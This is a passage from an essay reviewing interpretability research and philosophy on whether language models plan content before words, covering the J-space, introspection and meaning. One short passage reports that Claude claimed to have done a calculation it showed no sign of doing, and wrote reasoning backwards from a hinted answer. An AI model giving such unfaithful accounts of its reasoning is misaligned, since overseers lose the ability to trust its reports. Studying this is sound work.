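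One task was to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a "1" to refer to the second item. Eight tokens before that "1", the model wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction about how to sort. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model had written the comma because of the "1" it had yet to write.

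An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it was preparing for two different formulas at once, and it gave the right answer when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong one. This suggests that later training improves a model's choice of plan more than it creates the ability to plan, but the evidence is a handful of programs from one small model.

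How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it is writing. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding a route through a network of numbered points. They compressed the activations for the prompt into a code A, and the final activation behind each later token into a code B. They then calculated how much one reveals about the other:

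I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes and is zero if A and B are independent. For the grammar, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth token. For short routes, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second point along the way than about the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal. They also contained more information about a correct route that the model didn't take than about a false one, 7.6 times as much for short routes and 1.45 times as much for longer ones.

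These measurements suggest that a model learns to look ahead when doing so helps with its task. However, they show a statistical link rather than a cause, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat them as a direct measure of planning. Looking ahead may help less with ordinary prose. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in general text, the probes did no better eight tokens ahead than guessing common words. Similar probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came an average of about eight tokens after the line break.

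However, a speaker can plan to praise her colleague without having chosen "sane" or "patient". A probe for particular tokens would miss such a plan, so Ma and Rui's result counts against long-range planning of words but is little evidence against long-range planning of content. The models in these studies are also much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. They expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning too, because a model trained that way has to continue from a badly chosen "a", whereas ordinary training always supplies the correct next word.

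### Representing a future and using it to choose

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one when they say that a model plans: that the model contains information about a possible future, that it performs a computation that builds or updates that information, and that the information affects what it chooses. Each claim needs its own evidence. In Ma and Rui's experiment, the largest Qwen and Llama models contained information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there, while Gemma-3-27B both contained and used it.

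Sion's own experiment tested choices between paths rather than words. The model Gemma-4-31B was given a description of a small network of paths with rewards at the ends, and had to answer A or B. Sion used a probe on the activations just before the answer to predict which point lay two steps along the path the model was about to reject. The test covered 293 pairs of related networks, and a pair counted as a success only if the prediction was right for both networks. The probe succeeded on 2 percent of the pairs, compared with 19.5 percent for a simple program that used only features of the text and the model's choice.

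A follow-up prevented the probe from finding the rejected path by identifying the path the model had chosen and ruling it out. The new probe was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model contained no information about the rejected path, because a probe can miss information that is there.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. Sion first planned to look for the end of the rejected path, but in all 300 trial networks that point had the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have found it by picking the lowest number, and the result would have looked like evidence that the model had considered the path it rejected.

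### Disowning a word

Speakers who reject or correct a wrong word seem to compare it with something they had in mind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes an experiment that looks for a similar comparison in Anthropic's models. The experimenter inserts a word that doesn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In its next reply, the model says the word was an accident.

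The experimenter then reruns the same conversation, but adds a pattern of numbers that represents bread to the model's activations before the word appears. This time, the model's answer is that "bread" was intended. The text is the same in both cases, so the answer must depend partly on the model's earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models.

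A speaker who monitors herself can stop a wrong word before she says it, but the model judged the word only after it had appeared. A speaker also checks whether a word expresses her message, while the model may only have checked whether its earlier activations had made "bread" a likely output, which it could do without having a message. Even so, the result counts against the view that a model can judge its words only by rereading them.

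Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated a related experiment on large open models, which had to say whether someone had planted a concept in their activations and, if so, which one. The models could often tell that something was unusual but couldn't reliably say what it was, and tended to name common, concrete things instead. A model's report that it intended a word is therefore poor evidence of what its activations contained. This doesn't refute the "bread" result, since judging a word that someone supplies is easier than naming a concept unaided.

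### Reasoning written out before the answer

Models that reason in writing can use it to work out what to say, but sometimes the answer comes first and the model makes the reasoning fit. Anthropic's researchers compared what Claude wrote with its features. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and its features included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

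So written reasoning can prepare an answer or merely justify one, and the text alone doesn't show which. When it does prepare the answer, it does part of what a message does, by settling content that then guides the wording. But written reasoning is already in words, unlike a message in Levelt's sense, so it is more like a speaker rehearsing under her breath. It also leaves the original question open, because we can still ask what guided the choice of words in the reasoning itself.

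*Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech system that separates the two stages into a "Formulation Brain" that reasons and an "Articulation Brain" that talks. The first writes 80 tokens of reasoning at a time. The second reads them and produces the next stretch of speech while the first continues reasoning. The table shows the percentage of spoken mathematics questions the system answered correctly, depending on when it reasoned.

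| When the system reasons | Arithmetic | Reasoning problems | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 47.6 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
| Before it starts to speak | 89.0 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| While speaking, after a head start of 80 tokens | 86.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| While speaking, with no head start | 77.3 | 94.9 | 92.8 |

The 70.6 percent score overstates how good the design is, because the speech model it was built on scored 88.8 percent as released. In the other rows, starting to speak at once did not lower the system's score on reasoning problems but lowered its arithmetic score by almost 12 points, probably because the answer to a sum comes early in the reply, before the reasoning has reached it. Ferreira and Swets's volunteers, who had to start speaking before a deadline, also seem to have been calculating as they spoke, though they could slow down to finish.

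The two "brains" are copies of one model with the same weights, and they communicate through text. One formulates and the other speaks, but both do so by producing tokens. Giving the model content to work from improves its speech, but this doesn't show that the content can exist in a form other than words.

To study reasoning before an answer, researchers have to look at steps that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The features for the state had determined the answer, although "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the reply.

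## Concepts inside a model that are not its next word

The features that led Claude from Dallas to "Austin" might have represented the state of Texas, or only the word "Texas", which the model never wrote. Experiments in one language can hardly distinguish these possibilities. But different languages have different words for the same thing, so activations that serve the same function in English, French and Chinese are less likely to represent a particular word.

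### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In the study that included the Texas experiment, Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features represented the language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Haiku gave the word for "cold" in the language of the question.

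Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on prompts that ask for the translation of a single word. They could change the concept and keep the language, for example from the Italian for "book" to the Italian for "lemon", or change the language and keep the concept. They then averaged the activations for one concept over several languages and patched in the average. The models translated better with the average than without it, whereas the average should have been useless if each language had its own way of representing the concept.

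This is good evidence that the languages share something, but it doesn't show what, because an average keeps whatever its parts have in common. The shared part could be a concept that belongs to no language or an English word that the model uses for all of them.

An experiment by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggests that a model may use English words internally even when it answers in Chinese. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 (small), and it answered 大 (big). In the model's middle layers, they found patterns for "Chinese" and for the English words "big" and "bigger". When they replaced the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 (long).

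In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests two ways this could mislead. First, the patterns for an English word and its Chinese translation may be so similar that changing one changes the other. Second, English words may generally get larger scores, which would move them up any list of the strongest patterns. Nanda's team did find the same effect in Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, though he suspects that such models work in a mixture of the two languages.

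### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues found these patterns with a new method, the Jacobian lens, which is based on how an activation affects what the model writes, both immediately and later. The logit lens instead treats an activation as if it came from the model's last layer.

Let h_{ℓ,t} be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_{final,t′} be the activation after the last layer at the same position or a later one. If we change the first by a small amount δ, the second changes by approximately

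Δh_{final,t′} ≈ (∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of each number in the earlier activation on each number in the final one. A table calculated from a single text mixes two things: what the activation generally disposes the model to say, and the particular use that the model makes of it in that text. To isolate the general disposition, the researchers averaged the tables over positions and over 1,000 texts:

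J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}], for all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

Suppose adding 0.1 to one number in an activation raises the later score of "sheep" by 0.06 in a text about farming, 0.02 in a recipe and 0.01 in a news report. The average effect is 0.03, or 0.3 per unit, so the lens will count this number towards "sheep". Adding 0.1 to another number might raise the score by 0.06 in the farming text but lower it by 0.05 in the recipe and 0.01 in the news report. The average effect would then be zero, so the lens will not count that number towards "sheep".

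To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's usual scoring step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, and W_U contains the model's list of numbers for each token. Without J_ℓ, this would be the logit lens. The result ranks the tokens that such an activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

The lens also yields a pattern for every token, a list of numbers as long as an activation. The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by adding up a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, it would include almost any activation, because there are more tokens than numbers in an activation. The part of real activations inside the J-space never accounts for more than about a tenth of their variance.

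Finally, the patterns allow the researchers to exchange one word for another. They estimate how strongly the patterns for two tokens, v_s and v_t, are present in an activation h, and then swap the two strengths, c_s and c_t. This works out as

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

When Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers contain the pattern for "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". On 50 questions of this kind, swaps with a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

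The model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number, because swapping the animals worked best about 17 percent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the numbers did. This difference is evidence against the animal swap having changed the answer directly, which would have happened if the spider pattern contained a little of the pattern for "8".

### A sum in the middle of a sentence

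The spider is a step toward the next word, but Gurnee and colleagues also looked for content unrelated to the words the model is writing. They told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied it correctly. Partway through "crookedly", at the token "ook", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier middle layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it listed "edly", the token that completes the word.

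In a similar test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence, and the lens listed "orange" and "lemon". Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. The arithmetic test is better evidence because its prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven", and mentioning a topic can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it.

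With a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of the steps appeared in order. In Opus 4.5, "21" reached the top of the lens's list about 71 percent of the way through the layers, "42" about eight percentage points later, and "49" only near the end. Activation patching showed that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens listed it.

A model that only found the next word would not need to compute "seven" while writing "crookedly". Someone who does a sum in her head while copying a sentence isn't preparing to say the sum. The experiment shows that the same layers can carry content that is independent of the wording they produce. The instruction makes this an unusual case, however, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model holds unrelated content when nobody asks it to.

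### Changing the language a model names but not the one it writes

The clearest separation between a concept and the next word comes from a test with a Spanish passage that never names its language. Gurnee and colleagues swapped Sonnet 4.5's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
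| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions about the language changed almost every time, while the continuations and the detection of the French sentence hardly changed. "Spanish" was in the J-space during all of these tasks, so judging by the lens alone, it would have seemed to matter to all of them.

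This looks like a separation between knowing a fact and speaking in accordance with it. A Spanish speaker likewise chooses Spanish words without first thinking "this is Spanish". But this separation also means that much of what determines a model's wording, even the choice of language, lies outside the J-space.

The researchers then removed the contents of the J-space. At each position, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten strongest patterns from the activation. They spared any token that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect silent content more than the output.

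Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. It answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a text was positive or negative and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But when the researchers deleted patterns over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance in school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

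In ordinary prose, the damaged model tended to produce plausible but generic text. For example, it might fail to use the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, which the undamaged model would have worked out from the context. S.O., the former professor who could calculate but could not name a picture, had almost the reverse problem.

If a model only retrieved words, it would be hard to explain how researchers could remove so much of its reasoning and leave its wording fluent. However, the removal did not cleanly separate words from thought. Translation got worse, though it might seem a matter of finding words, while answering multiple-choice questions, which might seem to need thought, did not. Removing more patterns, or removing them in later layers, also made the text less coherent.

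### The last layers turn to the next token

The switch from "seven" to "edly" is typical. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens lists mostly noise. From there to about 92 percent of the way through, it lists words that are often neither in the text nor about to appear, and the top word tends to stay the same from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the list changes with every token, and its top entry is usually the token the model will write. Gurnee and colleagues call these the motor layers, after the parts of the brain that control movement.

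The early noise could mean that nothing in those layers is ready to influence the model's words, or that the lens can't decode what is there. The same study gives a reason to doubt earlier evidence from Gupta and colleagues, who used the tuned lens on other models and found candidates for the next word already in the early layers. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, that lens's success came almost entirely from a part of its correction that is the same for every text and predicts common tokens without using the activation.

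In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found a difference between the earlier and later middle layers. The model read passages that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was told either to name the country or to name any country except that one. When the researchers removed the pattern for "France" from the later middle layers, the model became less likely to write "France" under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but the model wrote "France" about five times as often when told to avoid it.

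So the model needs the earlier pattern to avoid outputting a word and the later one to output it. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to Levelt's distinction between having a concept and selecting a word for it. It also resembles the check in WEAVER++, which can reject a word only by comparing it with the intended concept. But Levelt's stages differ in kind, since a lemma has grammar and a message does not, while the researchers used patterns for the same token to find both of the model's stages.

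### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that Gurnee and colleagues were testing. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work separately, and a small shared "workspace" makes selected information available to all of them. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache ask whether such a workspace would make Claude conscious, but they spend much of it discussing how far the J-space works like a workspace.

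They accept that it meets their main condition, that the model can select a piece of information and use it for whatever the task requires. In one experiment, replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. They also find it striking that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, which suggests to them that a shared workspace may be a general solution for chaining steps of reasoning.

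Dehaene and Naccache had doubts about the J-space's capacity, because it seemed to hold about 25 things at once, while people can hold perhaps three or four in mind. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, almost the whole list of 80 was in the J-space after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the 25 patterns are mostly different facets of one or two ideas.

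The researchers also tested whether contents enter the J-space all at once, as they think happens in the brain. They blended the initial activations for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, the activation was close to that for one country or the other.

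Large differences remain. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought going for as long as a person needs it, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once and can return to earlier results only through attention or its own text. Still, preliminary results suggest that the J-space helps carry information across intervening words. In the test sequences, the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start, for example, meant "river" at the end. Removing the J-space made the model worse at producing the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent.

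The two neuroscientists discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft of the commentary. The result could also strengthen the case for their theory. But they requested several of the experiments, and the results of these could have counted against Anthropic's interpretation.

### Objections to the workspace

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much less impressed. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he points out that the Jacobian lens measures how much an activation affects what the model may say, so it is no surprise that the model can report what the lens finds. In his view, most of the other results follow too, because information available for report is also available for reasoning. He adds that the logit lens, a cruder measure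 of the same thing, finds much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

Hoel also objects that the researchers excluded the last layers from the workspace simply because the lens finds the next token there. The researchers admit this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc". Their comparison of the layers shows three distinct blocks in Sonnet 4.5, but they say the transitions are more gradual in some other models. Hoel cites an outside analysis that found no such sharp blocks in open models.

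Hoel is right that the first result was close to guaranteed, but the others were not. The formula for the lens doesn't imply that exchanging Spanish for French should change which author the model names but not the language it writes in, or that removing the patterns should leave its text fluent. The boundaries matter a great deal to the argument that a model has a workspace like the brain's, but less to the stage claim. That claim is hard to defend if any content beyond the next word guides what a model writes, however gradually the layers change.

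Evidence that other models work this way is limited. Nanda's team reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, but the effects on what the model reported were weak. In questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer worked better at every layer than swapping the step, so the model may not have been reasoning through the step. The tests with arithmetic and poetry failed. Nanda thinks that the model may be less capable or that his team may have made mistakes. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applied the lens to the small model Gemma 3 4B and found "spider" in the middle layers, followed by "legs", but this result came from a single prompt.

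Even in Claude, the method often fails. Swaps like the one between France and China gave the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Swaps worked worst with number words, perhaps because the way the model represents small numbers doesn't match the patterns for their names.

### Unspoken words or concepts

Hoel suggests that we could just as well call the J-space an inner monologue. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the way some people think in words without saying them aloud. If the J-space is only an inner monologue, the experiments have found words that the model retrieves but doesn't write, and they still haven't found the stage before word retrieval.

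The lens can't settle this by itself, because it has one pattern per token and so shows everything it detects as a word. A concept with no single token appears in fragments, if at all. For example, when a question depended on photosynthesis, the lens listed "phot". The lens will also miss anything a model represents in a form that is not ready to influence the model's words.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared what the lens captures with what it leaves out. Without using the lens, they obtained a pattern for each of many concepts by recording the model's activations when they asked it about that concept, such as soccer. Only 6 or 7 percent of the variance of a typical pattern lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, and swapped part of that item's pattern for the same part of another's. Swapping the small part inside the J-space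 brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the large part outside it.

For questions with an unstated step, the corresponding figures for changing the answer were 61 and 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 when the researchers kept the swapped concept out of the J-space in later layers. So the model represents a great deal about a concept in ways that are not tied to words, but this material seems to affect its answers mostly through patterns that are tied to words. This is the best evidence for the inner monologue, though all of these tasks end in a one-word answer, which may favour the patterns closest to words.

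Other contents guide the output without being tied to words. For example, Claude keeps a count of characters when it continues a text with lines of a fixed width. The lens listed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the line broke. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the lens. The model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it. The model uses a wordless form of the count for the routine task, and puts the same information into a form tied to words when it has to do something new with it.

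However, something can be tied to a word without being a word. In Levelt's theory, a message consists of lexical concepts, and the speaker selects words for them afterwards. Several results suggest that the contents of the J-space are more like lexical concepts than selected words. In the Chinese experiment, the pattern for "big" led to the right word, although "big" itself would have been the wrong word to write. The pattern for "spider" led to a number. When a list of a few animals fills the J-space with dozens of others, the model is more likely to be representing the category of animals, which lies close to the patterns for all its members, than to have selected all of those names.

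In a variant of the method, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations over passages leading up to a word. They did this for about 12,700 common words, including many that take several tokens. When they replaced the pattern for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German. They couldn't do this with the pattern for "tch", the first token of Tchaikovsky's name. The model therefore has something that stands for Tchaikovsky as a whole. But since the researchers found this pattern by looking at moments when the model was about to write the name, it may represent only the name rather than the person.

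In the commentary that Anthropic invited, the consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that the J-space only approximates a space of real concepts. That space might have one representation for a dog and another for a sheepdog, whereas the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "chien". Nanda proposes that word patterns would come close to this space because many parts of a network need a shared way to represent a concept such as basketball. Since the model sometimes has to write "basketball", the pattern that leads to the word is a natural one for them to share. This is plausible, but nobody has yet found the space of concepts and compared it with the J-space.

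Butlin and colleagues also mention separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. The lens can't detect this difference, since it would list "man", "lion" and "kill" whether the man killed the lion or the lion killed the man. A speaker's message has to specify who did what to whom, a distinction that S.A. and S.O. could no longer make from sentences. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list of active words doesn't show how the model combines them, and they expect that there is more structure to find. So far, studies of the J-space have found concepts that a message could include, but not the relations between them that a message also needs.

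### Describing an activation in sentences

Sentences can express who did what to whom, so a method that describes activations in sentences might reveal what the lens misses. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, attempt this. They turn an activation into a written description, then try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to contain much of the information in the activation.

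Gurnee and colleagues note that such descriptions can express relations and multi-word concepts, but that they take much more computation to produce and may include details with no basis in the activation. The training doesn't rule this out. If a description says that a farmer is shearing a sheep in spring, the farmer and the sheep may be enough to rebuild the activation accurately, so the description could score well even if the spring was invented. Nanda considers the method decent but doesn't trust its descriptions enough to judge other methods against them. He counts agreement between the two methods as only modest support, since both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary.

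An accurate description of an activation wouldn't show that the activation was verbal, just as a caption doesn't show that a photograph contains words. It also wouldn't show that the model uses the relation described. To test that, researchers would have to change a single relation in the activation, so that the lion killed the man instead of the reverse, and see whether the model's next sentences changed to match.

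## Would a missing stage show that thought is missing?

Suppose researchers established that a language model never represents who did what to whom before it writes a sentence. The model would then have the parts of a message but not the whole, and the claim that it reproduces only the word-retrieval stage would be largely right. Concluding that it does not think would still require premise 3 in its strong form, that nothing can think unless it settles what to express before it finds the words.

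### Stages without thought, and thought without stages

Some programs have the stages and plainly don't think. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe older text generators that turn a weather simulation into a written forecast, or the scoring record of a match into a news story. Engineers designed them as a pipeline of decisions from data to grammatical sentences. Such a program has the information that rain is coming before it has the word "rain", the order that language models supposedly lack, yet nobody concludes that it has thoughts about the weather.

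If the weather data isn't a real message because the program doesn't mean anything by it, then we have to know whether a system thinks before we can say whether it has a message, so looking for the stage can't tell us whether the system thinks.

Examples of thought without the stages are just as easy to find, unless one denies that animals think. Gottlieb and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Cameron Buckner about lions that don't normally hunt giraffes. These lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them, so they attack it there. Buckner counts a lioness's judgement about such a giraffe as a simple form of inference, even though she isn't preparing to say anything. S.A., who could reason despite severe aphasia, is a human example.

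Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks a real ability whenever it does a task differently from people. In their example, a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no human uses that method, while one that only looks up memorised sums can't. So a model's method matters because it must work on new cases, but it doesn't have to resemble ours.

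### Whether a model can mean what it writes

Many critics argue that models lack any intention to communicate, rather than a stage of speech. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how the two islanders use the word "tree" and can imitate either of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus can't understand what a catapult is because, like a model that learns from text alone, it has encountered only the form of messages and never the things they are about.

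Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that text does connect a model to the world, since cats cause people to write about cats. The connection is indirect, but a barometer also represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. They argue that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They concede that there is little direct evidence that models form such hypotheses, and they have no firm view about the octopus.

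They also describe a 2022 experiment on how much a system can learn from form alone. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few names of reddish colours with the numbers that computers use to display them. GPT-3 could then match names of blues to their numbers. It might have memorised such numbers from web pages, so the researchers also tested it with colours whose numbers they had shifted in a consistent way. The model seems to have learned how colours relate to one another without having seen any. This is less than knowing what red looks like, but more than we would expect from Bender and Koller's argument. Their argument also doesn't apply to models that learn from images as well as text.

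Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a different argument, one that doesn't depend on contact with the world. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that what she said is false, even though a cricket bat is stuck there, so her intention must settle what "bat" means. A language model has no such intention, they argue, so when it produces the word "bat", the word means neither the animal nor the sports equipment. Readers supply a meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it.

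Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying models even implicit intentions are weaker. One is that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. That is true of the table in which the model first looks up the token, but attention then changes the numbers according to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes apart a model's activations for the two meanings of "racket", because different words tend to appear near each. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences, and can't distinguish numbers that stand for words from numbers that stand for amino acids. But people see and hear even though a nerve cell can't distinguish impulses that began in the eye from impulses that began in the ear.

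They have a better argument about choice. When Sita decides how to answer a question, all the wordings she considers express the same belief. A model draws from tokens that may lead to different or even contradictory answers, because the formula for next-token prediction has no goal g. This argument fairly describes a model that answers "BMW" on one attempt and "Volvo" on the next. It fits less well where a planned rhyme or an unspoken "spider" limits what the model can write.

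Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Developers train them to produce text that human raters score highly, and nothing guarantees that any particular claim will score better than its opposite. A speaker with a communicative intention also intends the listener to recognise it, and it is hard to see what in the training would correspond to that. But Stone and Stojnić deny that words need such intentions to have meaning. A doctor who means to remind his child about a school test, but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake, has still sent the nurse an instruction. They find similar cases in Levelt's and Dell's theories of speech, where a speaker who means to say "tennis racket" may select "bat" instead and so say a word she didn't intend.

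The words must also mean something before we can call them false. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, deny that models can form communicative intentions. Yet they note that if "Peano" in a model's biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano referred to nobody, we couldn't say which parts of the biography were true. They would limit such reference to names and a few similar words. The reference of "here" and "us" usually depends on where a speaker is and whom she has in mind, and a model is not anywhere in the relevant sense.

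None of this decides whether models think. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. We can argue about whether the sentences mean anything when he says them, but he obviously has a mind. Conversely, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even if a model's words refer to things, as one theory holds, it doesn't follow that the model has mental states. Much thinking also has no audience, so even if models lack communicative intentions and never mean to tell us anything, they might still work things out.

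### Rationality and mere association

Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not. They call a thinker rational if, in most of its inferences, the premises support the conclusion. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain the argument, ChatGPT would not be rational because its premises would all be about which tokens tend to follow which, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world.

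That last step is open to doubt, because what people write is evidence about the world. If nearly everyone who completes "The capital of Illinois is" writes "Springfield", that is a good reason to believe that Springfield is the capital. The step also assumes that a model represents only tokens, which makes it hard to explain the experiment in which replacing Texas with California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

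Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the other premise. A teacher who finds a faulty inference in a student's homework concludes that the student reasoned badly, not that she didn't reason. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would be thinking. This argument works for ordinary mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang mean a system that never responds correctly to evidence. If none of the student's answers had anything to do with the questions, the teacher might well wonder whether she was doing mathematics. The dispute then depends on whether models ever respond to evidence, which experiments can help to answer.

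Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of training can make a next-word predictor perfectly rational. Any such system will give inconsistent probabilities, so someone could offer it a set of bets it is sure to lose. It will also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But people's judgements are inconsistent too, and Stoljar and Zhang require only that a thinker be rational by and large.

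Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate one idea with another. They base this on what it takes to change a train of thought. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel nauseated whenever she smells it, even if she knows that somebody had poisoned that plate. To break the association, she has to smell the dish many times without getting sick or come to connect it with something pleasant, whereas a good reason can change an inference.

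They argue that training changes a model the way repetition changes the nausea. A model that had read only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". Once it had read enough ordinary text, in which "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it would stop doing so. When human raters mark down a rude reply, the effect is like connecting the reply with something unpleasant.

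Conversation is the difficult case for Gottlieb and colleagues' view. If a user gives a model the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 and asks what goes with 4, it answers 9. They admit that this doesn't look much like association, but reply that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and that a conversation doesn't change the weights.

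But a person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change her mind, even if she forgets it an hour later. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's activations could hold beliefs that last only as long as the conversation. The lutefisk test also seems to support their suggestion. Telling someone about the poison doesn't remove her nausea, but telling a model a relevant fact often changes its answer at once. So the argument that models only associate is fairly convincing about how they learn from training, but not about what they do with a prompt.

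### Good at language, bad at thought

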